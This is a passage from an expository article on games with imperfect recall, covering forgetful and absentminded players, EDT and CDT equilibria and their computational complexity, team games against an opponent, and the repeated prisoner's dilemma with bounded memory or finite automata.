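For games in which players may forget more than this, Tewolde and colleagues study the easier problem of distinguishing games that have an exact equilibrium from games that don't even have an approximate one. They show that this problem is among the hardest in a class called Σ₂ᵖ, even for zero-sum games without absentmindedness. To check a proposed "yes" quickly, a computer would also need a device that solves NP problems instantly, because confirming an equilibrium means showing that no other strategy does better, and finding a forgetful player's best strategy is NP-hard in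 general.

The exact question involves complexity classes that deal with real numbers instead of short lists of symbols. A typical question in the class ∃R is whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution. A typical question in the larger class ∃∀R is whether some numbers satisfy the inequalities whatever values the other variables take. Whether an equilibrium exists is a question of this second form, because an equilibrium consists of strategies that do at least as well as every alternative. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the exact question is in ∃∀R and is at least as hard as any question in ∃R.

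Their proofs use the penalty game as a building block. The keeper moves first and can either leave, for a payoff of 0, or play on. If he plays on, a coin toss sends the players either to the penalty game or to another game, G. In an equilibrium he must always leave, because otherwise the players would sometimes reach the penalty game, where one of them always wants to change strategy. He can find a dive that holds any given strategy of the kicker's to 0 or less in the penalty game, so he is willing to leave only if the kicker can guarantee at least 0 in G. Deciding whether the whole game has an equilibrium is therefore as hard as working out what she can guarantee in G.

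Tewolde and colleagues show how to replace the coin toss with an absentminded player who picks left or right twice at one information set. She gets −1 if she picks the same direction twice. Otherwise, "left, right" leads to one continuation and "right, left" to the other. These two orders are equally likely whatever probabilities she uses. If the continuations have positive payoffs, she picks each direction with probability 1/2, because that makes a repeat least likely.

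### Changing one set, or one visit, at a time

Since a Nash equilibrium may not exist, Tewolde and colleagues apply the two weaker tests from the section on the passenger to games with several players. In an EDT equilibrium, no player can gain by changing the lottery at all visits to one information set, while a CDT equilibrium only requires that no player can gain by changing it at a single visit. In both cases, the other players' strategies stay fixed.

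Take one information set of a player whose expected payoff before play is U. Let μ(a) be the probability of action a there, and let α be another lottery that the player considers. In a CDT equilibrium,

Σ [α(a) − μ(a)] × ∂U/∂μ(a) ≤ 0

for every α, where the sum runs over the actions at the set. As the section on the driver showed, these derivatives measure what each action is worth at a single visit.

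Every Nash equilibrium is an EDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium. The ranking is the same as for a single player because we test each player's strategy while holding the other players' strategies fixed.

The forgetful kicker visits each of her information sets only once, so the two tests are the same for her. Three pairs of strategies pass. In one, both players toss fair coins throughout and she gets 0. In another, she always picks left and the keeper always dives left, so he saves every shot and she gets −1, the lowest payoff in the game. Changing either of her choices alone would produce a mismatch, which also gives her −1. Changing both would let her score every time, but neither test allows for that change. The third pair is the same with right in place of left. Under Wichardt's payoffs, she has even more reason not to change one choice alone, because doing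 so lowers her payoff from −1 to −5.

The loss from such an equilibrium can be arbitrarily large. When Ann is stuck on the worse side of her matching problem, staying there would pass both tests even if the better side had a payoff of a million.

### Why a CDT equilibrium always exists

*On equilibria in games with imperfect recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2019) proves that every finite game has an equilibrium under the single-visit test. The proof builds on the idea that Gilboa applied to the driver. It replaces each forgetful player with agents who act separately on the player's behalf, so no agent has an earlier move to forget. Agents who stand for visits to the same information set are interchangeable. Nash's method, adapted to games with such symmetries, gives an equilibrium in which interchangeable agents use the same lottery. These shared lotteries make up a behaviour strategy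 for the original player. No agent gains by changing alone, so the player doesn't gain by changing at a single visit.

The game between the agents can be enormous, so Tewolde and colleagues give a version of the proof that works directly on the original game. For each action a at an information set, let g(a) be the gain from switching to a at a single visit, as measured by the sum above. Now replace the probability μ(a) by

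[μ(a) + max(0, g(a))] / [1 + Σ max(0, g(b))],

where the sum runs over all actions b at that set. This rule moves probability towards actions that would have been better. It changes smoothly enough for Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to apply, so there are strategies that the rule leaves exactly as they were.

The average of g over the actions, weighted by μ, is zero, so at least one action played with positive probability has a gain of zero or less. For that action the numerator is μ(a), so the fraction can equal μ(a) only if the denominator is 1. This means no action has a positive gain, so the strategies are a CDT equilibrium. The proof works where Nash's fails because the payoff from a change at a single visit is linear in the new lottery, even when the payoff from changing the whole strategy is not.

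Lambert and colleagues illustrate their result with an absentminded driver who is fleeing from a policeman. He waits either at the first exit or further along the highway, and a camera ensures that he catches her if she takes the second exit. She gets 1 if she escapes and 0 if he catches her. If she continues with probability p at each exit and he waits at the first exit with probability q, she escapes with probability

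p²q + (1 − p)(1 − q).

This curve bends upwards in p, so she always does best to continue for certain or leave for certain. The policeman then knows where to wait, so the game has no Nash equilibrium.

Under the single-visit test, the players are in equilibrium when p is about 0.62 and q about 0.45. She then escapes 38% of the time, which is the lowest point on her curve. Such a point can pass the single-visit test, as it did for the driver with changed payoffs. Against the same policeman, she would escape 55% of the time by always taking the first exit and 45% of the time by never leaving the highway. Lambert and colleagues defend the test by arguing that a player often cannot control her future actions, but they accept that it suits some situations better than others. Their proof relies on frequency beliefs, and they leave open whether an equilibrium always exists under other rules for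 forming beliefs.

### A kicker who cannot tell her two choices apart

Tewolde and colleagues also consider an absentminded kicker who, unlike the kicker in the original game, doesn't know whether she is making her first or second choice. She therefore has one information set and must use the same lottery at both choices. They also vary one payoff, λ, which she gets when she picks left twice and the keeper dives left. When λ = −1, the payoffs are the same as in the original game. A higher λ means that the keeper is worse at stopping shots on the left.

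Each player now has only one information set, so changing how a player acts at that set means changing the whole strategy. EDT equilibria and Nash equilibria are therefore the same. Tewolde and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists if and only if λ is at least 3.

If λ is 3 or more, diving right is never worse for the keeper than diving left. When the kicker shoots left, he loses 3 instead of λ, and when she shoots right, he gains 1 instead of losing 3. If he always dives right, she does best to pick left both times and gets 3. He then has no reason to change, even at λ = 3, where he would lose 3 whichever way he dived. The game therefore has an equilibrium whenever λ is 3 or more.

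Now suppose λ is below 3. Let s be the probability that she picks left at each choice and t the probability that the keeper dives left. Her expected payoff is

[4 + (λ + 1)t]s² − 8ts + 4t − 1.

If the expression in square brackets is positive, the curve bends upwards in s, and she does best at one of its ends. If it is zero or negative, her payoff falls as s rises, and she does best with s = 0. Either way, she always picks the same side. If that side is left, the keeper dives left, because he then loses λ, which is less than the 3 he would lose otherwise. She then prefers right, the keeper switches to right, and she prefers left again, so no pair of strategies is stable.

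When λ = −1, a CDT equilibrium still exists in which both players toss fair coins. The kicker gets 0, although she could get 1 by always picking left or always picking right. The EDT test rejects this equilibrium because it lets her change both choices together. It also rejects the case where she always shoots to the side the keeper always dives to. The original kicker passed the test in that case because her two choices belonged to different information sets, so she could not change them together. The kicker who forgets more therefore faces a stricter test, and no strategy passes it.

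This example depends on absentmindedness, because without it the EDT and CDT tests agree and the result of Lambert and colleagues guarantees an equilibrium under both. When players can be absentminded, deciding whether an EDT equilibrium exists is as hard as the corresponding question for Nash equilibria. One of the proofs replaces the payoff λ with another game that the kicker plays alone. An equilibrium then exists if and only if she can get a payoff of at least 3 in that game, and deciding whether she can is among the hardest problems in ∃R.

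| Equilibrium | What a player may change | Does one always exist? | Difficulty, allowing small errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | The whole strategy | No | Deciding whether one exists is among the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ |
| EDT | All visits to one information set | Only without absentmindedness | Deciding whether one exists is among the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ |
| CDT | One visit | Yes | Finding one is among the hardest problems in PPAD |

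PPAD is a class of search problems in which a fixed-point argument guarantees a solution but may not provide a fast way to find it. Finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game, where nobody forgets anything, is equally hard. Checking whether given strategies form a CDT equilibrium is easy, because the gain from switching to a new lottery over actions is linear in that lottery, so it is enough to test each action by itself. Checking an EDT equilibrium may require maximizing a complicated polynomial.

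Tewolde and colleagues ask whether this makes CDT reasoning more suitable for agents with limited computing power. That depends on which CDT equilibrium the agents would find. The strategies in which the keeper saves every shot are also a CDT equilibrium, and being able to find an equilibrium easily does not help the kicker avoid that one.

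## Partners who cannot talk: a team against one opponent

In bridge, each partner sees only their own thirteen cards during the bidding. The partners want the same result, but they may pass information to each other only through bids and plays that their opponents also see. Game theorists can treat the partnership as one player, who looks at one hand, bids, and has forgotten that hand by the time the other partner's turn comes. This turns bridge from a four-player game into a two-player game in which both players have imperfect recall.

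*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out this translation for teams in general. The merged player takes over all the teammates' information sets. Conversely, a forgetful player can be split into a team with one teammate for each information set. Teammates who randomise separately play a behaviour strategy of the merged player, and teammates who draw a joint plan before the game play a mixed strategy. The translation cannot remove absentmindedness, because a teammate whose information set is reached twice in one play would be absentminded too.

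Partners may be unable to talk for reasons other than the rules of a game. Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals (2026), in *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games*, mention security. For example, guards from different agencies may protect the same site without being allowed to share what they know.

### The same game with two players and with one

Suppose Ann and Carol each pick left or right without seeing the other's choice, and Bob guesses a side. If their picks match and Bob guesses the other side, he pays the team 1. Otherwise nobody pays anything. *Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) analyses this game with Bob's two sides relabelled. The game is also the penalty game from the previous section, with the kicker's two choices given to two people. The team's average payoff equals the kicker's chance of scoring.

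The calculations for the kicker therefore apply here too. If Ann and Carol randomise separately, they can guarantee at most 1/4, which they get by each tossing a fair coin. If they secretly toss one coin together before the game and both follow it, they always match and Bob is wrong half the time, so they can guarantee 1/2.

Suppose Ann and Carol have no shared coin, and all three players toss their own. The team wins a quarter of the time. Ann cannot improve on this by herself, because whichever side she picks, Carol matches her half the time and Bob guesses the other side half the time. The same is true of Carol, and Bob does equally well with either guess, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

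If one forgetful player makes both picks instead, the tree, the information sets and the payoffs stay the same, but this player can switch from two coin tosses to "left twice", which wins half the time against Bob's coin. The coin tosses are then no longer an equilibrium, and the previous section showed that this game has no other. The team's equilibrium survives because a Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from changes by one player at a time, and no teammate controls both picks.

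With two teammates, the game also has bad equilibria. If Ann and Carol always go left and Bob always guesses left, the team gets nothing, and neither teammate can improve the result by changing only their own strategy. The same strategies passed the CDT and EDT tests for the forgetful kicker, since a teammate with one decision can change the action at only one information set.

### The best a team can guarantee

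In the same year as the debate about the driver, von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, proposed a way to choose among such equilibria. The teammates use the separate lotteries s₁, s₂, … that achieve

max over s₁, s₂, … of [min over t of U(s₁, s₂, …, t)],

where U is the team's expected payoff and t is the opponent's strategy. Together with a suitable reply by the opponent, these lotteries form a team-maxmin equilibrium. In the matching game, it consists of the three coin tosses.

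*Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) credits von Stengel and Koller with proving that no Nash equilibrium gives the team more than the maximum its lotteries can guarantee. In any Nash equilibrium, the opponent already plays his best response to the team's lotteries, so the team gets only what those lotteries guarantee, which cannot exceed the maximum.

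The maxmin lotteries always belong to a Nash equilibrium. Suppose instead that some teammate could gain by changing alone, whichever mixture of best replies the opponent used. For small changes, the team's payoff is almost linear, because the effect of a joint change is nearly the sum of the effects of the separate changes. The ordinary minimax theorem then gives one small joint change that helps against all of the opponent's best replies. That change would raise the team's guarantee, but the maxmin lotteries already make it as high as possible. So the opponent must have some mixture of best replies against which no teammate gains by changing alone.

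Other Nash equilibria can be much worse for the team. Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016) prove in *Team-maxmin equilibrium* that the ratio of the team-maxmin value to the team's value in the worst equilibrium can be infinite, even with two teammates, two actions each and payoffs of 0 and 1. In the matching game, for example, these values are 1/4 and 0.

Farina advises care with the word "equilibrium" here, because the maxmin and minmax values can differ, as they did for the kicker.

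### What permission to talk is worth

Farina uses envelopes to illustrate how a team can coordinate before play. The team writes several complete plans, each telling every member what to do in every situation, puts each in an envelope, and draws one at random just before the game. The members don't have to meet for the draw if they have already agreed on a list of plans and a rule for choosing among them, because each can apply the rule to the time on a shared clock and pick the same plan.

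Teammates can also use a secret random draw to hide the meaning of a public message from their opponent. In an example from Carminati and colleagues, chance picks 0 or 1 and shows it only to the first teammate, who publicly announces a number. The second teammate and the opponent then each guess what chance picked, and the team wins if the second teammate is right and the opponent is wrong. Without a shared random draw, the opponent can interpret the announcement as well as the second teammate can, and the team wins at most a quarter of the time. If the teammates secretly toss a coin beforehand to decide whether the announcement will be true or false, the second teammate always guesses correctly, while the opponent learns nothing and is wrong half the time.

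Talking privately during play can help a team even more. Celli and Gatti (2017), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, show this by adding a spy, a teammate who sees the opponent's move but has no choice to make. In the matching game, suppose Dave is the spy and sees Bob's guess before Ann and Carol pick. If he can then talk to them privately, he tells both to pick the other side, and they always win.

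| What the teammates may do | Strategy of the merged player | Chance of winning with Dave on the team | Finding the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise only separately | Behaviour strategy | 1/4 | NP-hard |
| Draw a joint plan before play | Mixed strategy | 1/2 | NP-hard |
| Talk privately during play | Strategy of a player who forgets nothing | 1 | Fast |

Basilico and colleagues found the largest factor by which a shared draw can raise the team's guarantee when everyone moves once and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. With n players, including the opponent, and m actions each, that factor is mⁿ⁻². This is because teammates choosing independently can keep at least 1/mⁿ⁻² of what their best joint lottery guarantees. The first teammate chooses each action as often as that lottery does, and each of the other n − 2 teammates chooses evenly among the actions the lottery gives them. Any combination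 of actions that had probability p in the joint lottery now has probability at least p/mⁿ⁻², and since no payoff is negative, the guarantee shrinks by at most the same factor. In the matching game, n = 3 and m = 2, so the factor is 2, and the shared draw reaches it by raising the guarantee from 1/4 to 1/2.

In games with several moves, the gains can grow with the size of the tree. Celli and Gatti show that in a three-player game with 2,048 end points, talking during play can be worth more than 45 times as much as planning beforehand. The average ratio was below 2 in the games of this size that they generated. But they drew the payoffs uniformly at random, so few of these games can have depended on exact coordination as the matching game does.

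### Why team games are hard to solve

If teammates can talk privately throughout the game, the team acts as one player with perfect recall. A computer can then find the team's best strategy quickly by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear function under linear constraints.

When teammates cannot coordinate at all, the team's payoff contains products of their probabilities, as the kicker's did. Improving one member's lottery at a time can therefore end at an equilibrium that only a joint change would improve. Basilico and colleagues report that a team-maxmin equilibrium may require irrational probabilities even with two teammates, and that even approximating its value is hard. Finding some approximate Nash equilibrium is much easier. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) cites a method whose running time grows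 only moderately with the size of the game and the precision required. But the equilibrium it finds may be a poor one, and in the matching game it could be the one worth nothing.

If a team coordinates before play, its payoff is linear in the probabilities of its joint plans, so an equilibrium exists and linear programming could find it. The difficulty is instead the number of plans, which is 2²⁰, or more than a million, for a team with 20 information sets and two actions at each. Celli and Gatti prove that the team never needs to use more plans than the opponent has sequences of actions, so the hard part is finding the right plans.

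Their method, column generation, starts with a few of the team's plans and solves the game with only those. It then looks for the team's best reply to the opponent's strategy in that solution. If the reply is a new plan, the method adds it to the list and solves the game again. Otherwise the current solution is an equilibrium. Finding the best reply is NP-hard, but integer optimisation programs can often do it in practice.

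Two opposing teams make the problem harder. Carminati and colleagues prove that computing the value when both teams coordinate before play is among the hardest problems in Δ₂ᵖ. This class contains the problems a computer could solve quickly if it could repeatedly query a device that solves NP problems instantly. If nobody can coordinate, finding the maxmin value is among the hardest problems in the larger class Σ₂ᵖ, even if a small error is allowed.

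### A coordinator who forgets nothing

Carminati and colleagues avoid listing complete plans by inventing a coordinator for each team. The coordinator knows only what all the teammates know and will not forget. If two poker players collude, for example, it knows the bets but not their cards. When one of them has to act, the coordinator prescribes an action for every card that player might hold, such as "raise with a king, otherwise fold". The player follows the part that applies. If the player raises, the coordinator learns that the card is a king.

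The coordinator never forgets anything, so methods for games with perfect recall can solve the new game. To use the solution, the teammates draw one of the coordinator's deterministic plans before play. Each then privately works out what the coordinator would prescribe, so they don't need to talk during play.

This convenience comes with many more actions. If a player may hold any of 13 cards and has two actions, the coordinator has 2¹³ = 8,192 prescriptions to choose from. Carminati and colleagues measure the problem by the information complexity k, roughly the number of pieces of private information that teammates may hold at one stage without sharing them. With b actions, the coordinator may have up to bᵏ prescriptions.

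The second step reduces the size again. Different sequences of prescriptions can leave the coordinator with the same list of possible positions, and the rest of the problem is then the same, so the method stores it only once. For a three-player version of one-card poker with eight ranks, the original tree has 8,401 positions, the coordinator's full game has about 618 million, and the merged version of the team's decisions has 1.8 million.

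The table compares this method with a recent form of column generation on games in which two players team up against a third. The times include both preparation and solving each game to a precision of 0.0001.

| Game | Positions in the original tree | k | Coordinator method | Column generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-card poker, 8 ranks | 8,401 | 16 | 98 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| One-card poker, 12 ranks | 33,001 | 24 | Ran out of memory | 1.4 seconds |
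| Leduc poker, 5 ranks, 1 bet per round | 98,606 | 10 | 21 seconds | 28 minutes |
| Leduc poker, 2 ranks, 5 bets per round | 1,299,005 | 4 | 43 seconds | More than 6 hours |
| Liar's dice, four-sided dice | 524,225 | 8 | 2½ minutes | 3 hours 19 minutes |

Leduc poker is a small poker game with two rounds of betting. The coordinator method works best in large games where teammates have little private information, and does badly in small games where they have a lot. The method solved a game of liar's dice between two teams of three in about 15 seconds, but the column-generation program could handle only three players, so the two can't be compared on that game. The method is much further from solving real poker, because two partners at Texas hold'em can each hold 1,326 different pairs of cards, which allows k to be as high as 2,652.

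### Teammates who must all use the same rule

The absent-minded driver must use the same lottery at both exits, so he resembles a team with the further restriction that all members use the same lottery. A team may face this restriction because, for example, its members are machines running the same software. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) studies such teams, mostly without an opponent.

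In the main example, two identical self-driving taxis each go to either people who need a ride home or people who need a ride to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis split up and 1 if they go to the same group. If both choose "work" with probability q, they earn 1 + 2q(1 − q) on average, which peaks at 1.5 when q is one half. They could earn 2 if one always chose "home" and the other "work", but they would need different rules to do so.

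The shared coin-tossing rule is nevertheless a Nash equilibrium, because a taxi earns 1.5 whatever it does when the other taxi tosses a fair coin. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that if no small change in the shared rule would help the team, then no member can help by changing its own rule alone, however large the change.

Their proof supposes that one member could gain by switching to some action a. If every member who uses the same rule instead shifts a small probability ε to a, the chance that exactly one member acts differently as a result is proportional to ε, while the chance that several do is proportional to ε² or less. For small enough ε, the gain from single switches outweighs any harm from simultaneous ones, so a small change in the shared rule would have helped after all. Emmons and colleagues say that Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem about the driver's single-visit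 test is perhaps the closest earlier result.

This means that designers who train one policy for a whole team can improve on such a rule only by retraining at least two members. In the taxi example, if one taxi chooses "work" with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, the team earns 1.52. Emmons and colleagues show that, outside some special cases, a locally best shared rule is stable against small joint changes like this only if it is deterministic. They then searched for the best shared rule in random games with two to five players and two to five actions. Depending on the size of the game, 36% to 60% of the best rules they found used randomisation and so were unstable.

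Sometimes a simple rule is best because the members cannot take different roles. In another of their examples, ten robots earn 1 if all choose a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the rest choose c, and nothing otherwise. If each robot independently chooses b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise, exactly one chooses b only 39% of the time, so they do better if all choose a.

### When one person differs from a team

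Basilico and colleagues assume that teammates can choose their strategies together but must draw their actions separately. Partners who can plan together could also agree to both go left if they expected Bob to toss a coin. The equilibrium with three coin tosses is therefore stable only if each partner has to decide alone whether to depart from the plan. Guards from two agencies may have to decide alone, but bridge partners can meet and revise their whole system. Carminati and colleagues merge teammates into one player so that the equilibrium test includes joint changes.

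A single person can always make such a change while still planning, so two separate teammates are a poor model of the kicker before the match. They model her better after her first choice, because she can no longer change it when she makes the second. Coordination before play creates the opposite problem, because Ann and Carol can easily remember a joint coin toss, but the kicker is supposed to have forgotten the choice that the toss would reveal.

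The difference is sharpest when one person makes both choices at the same information set. In another version of the taxi example, each group needs both taxis, so the team earns 1 if the taxis go to the same place and nothing if they split up. Tossing fair coins is still a Nash equilibrium, since neither taxi can do better while the other keeps tossing a coin, but it is now the worst shared rule, with an average of 1/2. An absentminded person who made both choices could earn 1 by always choosing "home", and might well expect to make the same choice at the other visit if they decide on "home" now.

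## Repeated prisoner's dilemma between players with bounded memory

Forgetting left the penalty kicker with no equilibrium. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a limit on memory can have the opposite effect and create an equilibrium that is better for both players. In each round, Ann and Bob each cooperate or defect, with these payoffs (Ann's first):

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
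| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Ann defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 1 more than cooperating in any single round, whatever the other player does. Ann and Bob play 100 rounds, see each other's move after every round, and each try to maximise their own total.

If nothing limits their memory, both players defect in every round. In round 100 there is no future to protect, so they defect. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. No Nash equilibrium leads to cooperation. In the last round in which a player might cooperate, that player could gain 1 by defecting instead, then keep defecting and get at least 1 in each later round, which is all those rounds would have given anyway. So each player gets 100, although both could have had 300 by always cooperating.

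### A machine with two states

A finite automaton, or machine, has a finite number of states, one of which is the starting state. Each state specifies an action, and a rule determines the next state from the current one and the opponent's latest move. The machine's only record of the game is its current state. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* measures a strategy's complexity by the number of states in the smallest machine that can carry it out.

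The strategy known as Grim cooperates until the other player defects, and defects forever after that. It needs two states:

| State | Action | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly (start) | Cooperate | Friendly | Hostile |
| Hostile | Defect | Hostile | Hostile |

A state works like an information set, because the machine must act the same way whenever it is in that state. When two Grim machines play each other, each is in its friendly state 100 times, so this is a case of absentmindedness.

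### Why defecting in the last round takes 100 states

If each player must choose a machine with at least 2 and fewer than 100 states, it is an equilibrium for both to choose Grim and cooperate throughout.

To see why, suppose Bob uses Grim and Ann's machine first defects in round t. She earns 3 in each of the t − 1 rounds before that, 4 in round t, and at most 1 in each of the 100 − t rounds after it. Her total is at most

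3(t − 1) + 4 + (100 − t) = 2t + 101.

This is 301 if t = 100, but no more than 299 if she defects earlier. She can therefore beat 300 only by cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last.

A machine that cooperates until round 100 and then defects needs 100 states. Bob cooperates in each of the first 99 rounds, so the next state of Ann's machine depends only on its current state. If the machine were in the same state in two rounds, it would keep repeating the states it went through from the first of those rounds until the second. It cooperates in all of these states, since they occur before round 100, so it would never defect. The machine must therefore be in a different state in each round. Choosing at random among the permitted machines does not help Ann either, since none of them earns more than 300.

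The memory limit adds this equilibrium but keeps the old one, because both players can still choose machines that always defect. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) also finds that perfect recall can hurt players, but leaves open whether results on memory in repeated games fit its framework.

The limit on memory must cover every way of keeping track of the round. If the players had a clock that showed the round number, two states would be enough to follow Grim for 99 rounds and defect in the last. Cooperation would then unravel as before. The clock would get around the limit, like the knot that the absent-minded driver may not tie in his handkerchief.

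*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) studies a restriction even closer to the driver's. Each player picks one probability of following Grim and uses it at every point in the game. If the game has H rounds, following Grim for certain is an equilibrium exactly when

(H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R),

where R is the payoff when both cooperate, P the payoff when both defect, and T the payoff from defecting alone. With Ann and Bob's payoffs, two rounds are enough. A player who follows Grim slightly less often has a small chance of gaining T − R in each round, but also a small chance of losing R − P in every round after it.

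### Machines that can count

If the limit is 100 states or more, a machine that counts rounds can earn 301 against Grim, so the equilibrium above no longer holds. Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) proved that cooperation is still possible in equilibria where players choose their machines at random. For any positive whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and the limits on both machines lie between T^(1/k) and T^k states, some equilibrium gives each player an average payoff per round within 1/k of the payoff from mutual cooperation.

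Roughly, the players begin with a long, unpredictable exchange of moves. A machine needs so many states to follow this exchange that it has too few left to count the remaining rounds.

Aumann and Sorin (1989), in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, give the example of a million states for 100 rounds. This makes the result more interesting than the 99-state example, since any person or computer can count to 100. However, the theorem applies only to sufficiently long games, so it does not by itself show that 100 rounds are enough.

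Neyman's later paper, *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, shows that a suitable limit on just one of the two machines is enough, and that this limit may grow with the number of rounds if it grows more slowly than exponentially. As the game gets longer, equilibrium payoffs come close to every feasible pair of average payoffs that gives both players at least what they can guarantee themselves, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma.

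A machine with a separate state for every possible sequence of the opponent's past moves can carry out any strategy. The number of states it needs grows exponentially with the number of rounds, and for 100 rounds it is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁹⁹ = 2¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 10³⁰. If both players may use machines of that size, every equilibrium again leads to defection in every round.

### Seeing only the last k rounds

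A player with bounded recall sees only the last k rounds. This restriction can also sustain cooperation for 100 rounds if the players have no clock. Suppose both cooperate in the first round, and afterwards cooperate only if both cooperated in the round before. With a recall of 98 rounds or fewer, rounds 99 and 100 look the same to a player who has seen only cooperation, so neither player can wait until round 100 to defect.

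Limiting the number of rounds a player can recall differs from limiting the number of states in its machine. A player who sees only the last 98 rounds can distinguish 4⁹⁸ different records, far more than a machine with 100 states can, but cannot count 100 identical rounds. Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, points out that a machine can be designed to retain selected information, while a player with bounded recall always retains the most recent. For example, Grim's hostile state records only that the opponent once defected.

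A player who sees only the opponent's last k moves cannot permanently punish a defection. If Bob defects once and then cooperates k times, Ann sees the same record as if he had always cooperated, so she has to treat him the same way.

If Ann also sees her own moves, her defections can keep the punishment going. Under the rule in the 100-round example, one defection makes both players defect in every later round, even though they remember only one round. But *The Bounded Memory Folk Theorem* (Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian, 2011) uses an infinitely repeated game to show that this method fails for some other agreements.

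In their example, the players take turns defecting. With the payoffs above, each earns 2 on average, more than the 1 they would get if both always defected. Any departure from the agreement is supposed to lead to permanent defection. Suppose that Ann and Bob remember three rounds, with Ann's move first in each:

(defect, defect), (cooperate, defect), (defect, cooperate).

The first of these rounds breaks the agreement, so both players should defect now. But if Ann cooperates while Bob defects, that round drops out of memory, the last three rounds fit the agreement, and the players go back to taking turns. Ann loses 1 now but earns an average of 2 instead of 1 from then on, so if she is patient, she will not carry out the punishment.

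The players could change the rule so that they resume taking turns after this record. But then Bob would want to cooperate one round earlier to produce the record, and the rule would need another exception. Repeating this argument removes every punishment. A longer memory does not help, because the bad round still drops out eventually.

Mailath and Olszewski (2008), in *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring*, describe a temporary punishment that works when the players want to cooperate in every round. Each player cooperates if both cooperated in all of the last L rounds or both defected in all of them, and otherwise defects. A single defection leads to L rounds of punishment, after which the players cooperate again. With the payoffs above, L = 1 is enough to deter patient players, since the defector gains 1 and then loses 2.

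For more complicated agreements, Mailath and Olszewski set aside certain rounds in which players use their moves to announce whether to continue or punish, so players need a clock to know which rounds these are. Barlo and colleagues instead insert recognisable sequences of moves, which they compare to rituals, so that players can tell from recent play what to do next. They use these sequences to prove a bounded-recall version of the folk theorem, which says that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to. In their version, players can get as close as they like to such payoffs with a finite memory.

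### When one round is enough

Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2009), in *Repeated games with one-memory*, had already proved a folk theorem for players who remember only the previous round, provided they have a rich enough choice of actions. For instance, two firms that can set any price could use differences of a fraction of a cent to record what happened earlier, so each firm would need to see only the last pair of prices. With two players, the theorem also requires a punishment that works against both.

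Players with only a few actions may be unable to encode enough information in them. In some such games, players who remember only one round cannot sustain any efficient outcome, meaning one where no player can be made better off without making another worse off.

Recent work applies these models to pricing programs. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) studies firms that learn by trial and error and respond only to the last period's actions, and gives a procedure for checking whether their strategies form an equilibrium after every history. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) examines how the length of players' recall affects which equilibrium they reach through learning.

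### How much more memory gives an advantage

Long memory would seem most useful in a zero-sum game such as matching pennies, where a player who can predict the opponent wins. Each player picks heads or tails, and one wins if the picks match while the other wins if they differ. In an infinitely repeated game, a player who knows the opponent's machine can earn the highest possible long-run average payoff with no more states than that machine has. More states can help only if the player does not know which machine the opponent drew.

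Ben-Porath proved that a moderately larger machine gives a player almost no advantage. Suppose one player's machine has n states and the other's has a larger number that grows more slowly than exponentially in n. As n increases, the value of the repeated game approaches the value of a single round, which is zero in matching pennies.

The player with the smaller machine can draw a random list of n moves and repeat it. For any given state at the start of the list, the chance that the opponent's machine correctly predicts clearly more than half of the moves shrinks exponentially with n. The opponent therefore needs exponentially many states to predict most lists well. With that many, the opponent can identify the list and eventually win every round.

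Ehud Lehrer proved a similar result for bounded recall in 1988. The disadvantage of remembering only n rounds vanishes as n grows, provided the opponent's longer recall is less than exponential in n. In Neyman's version of the proof, the player repeats a random list of moves much longer than the opponent's recall. In almost every such list, no stretch of n moves appears twice, so the player can find the right place by looking at the last n moves. The opponent sees too little of the list to predict what comes next. In *The strategic value of recall*, Peretz (2012) gives an explicit formula for the limiting value in terms of the players' recall and the length of the game.

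A player may be able to respond optimally even with less memory than the opponent. *Can I Afford to Remember Less Than You?* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) examines the conditions under which this is possible.

With three players, two of them can use longer memory in place of a secret shared draw. In the previous section's matching game, Ann and Carol could guarantee a 1/4 chance of winning by randomising separately, or 1/2 with a shared draw that Bob did not see. If the game is repeated and their machines are much larger than Bob's, it follows from Neyman's results that they can win about half the time by agreeing on a fixed list of moves. They don't need to keep the list secret, because Bob's machine is too small to follow it.

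### Forgetting past grievances

Aumann and Sorin use bounded recall to study players who want the same outcome but may fail to reach it. Suppose Ann and Carol earn 2 each if both go right, 1 each if both go left, and nothing if they go different ways. Both always going left is an equilibrium, even if they play repeatedly.

Now suppose each player thinks there is a small chance that the other follows a fixed rule instead of trying to earn as much as possible. Each rule depends only on the other player's last few moves, and the possible rules include always going left and always going right. Aumann and Sorin prove that if the game is long enough, pure-strategy equilibria exist and all of them give both players close to 2 on average. The same holds for any two-player game in which one outcome is better for both players than every other.

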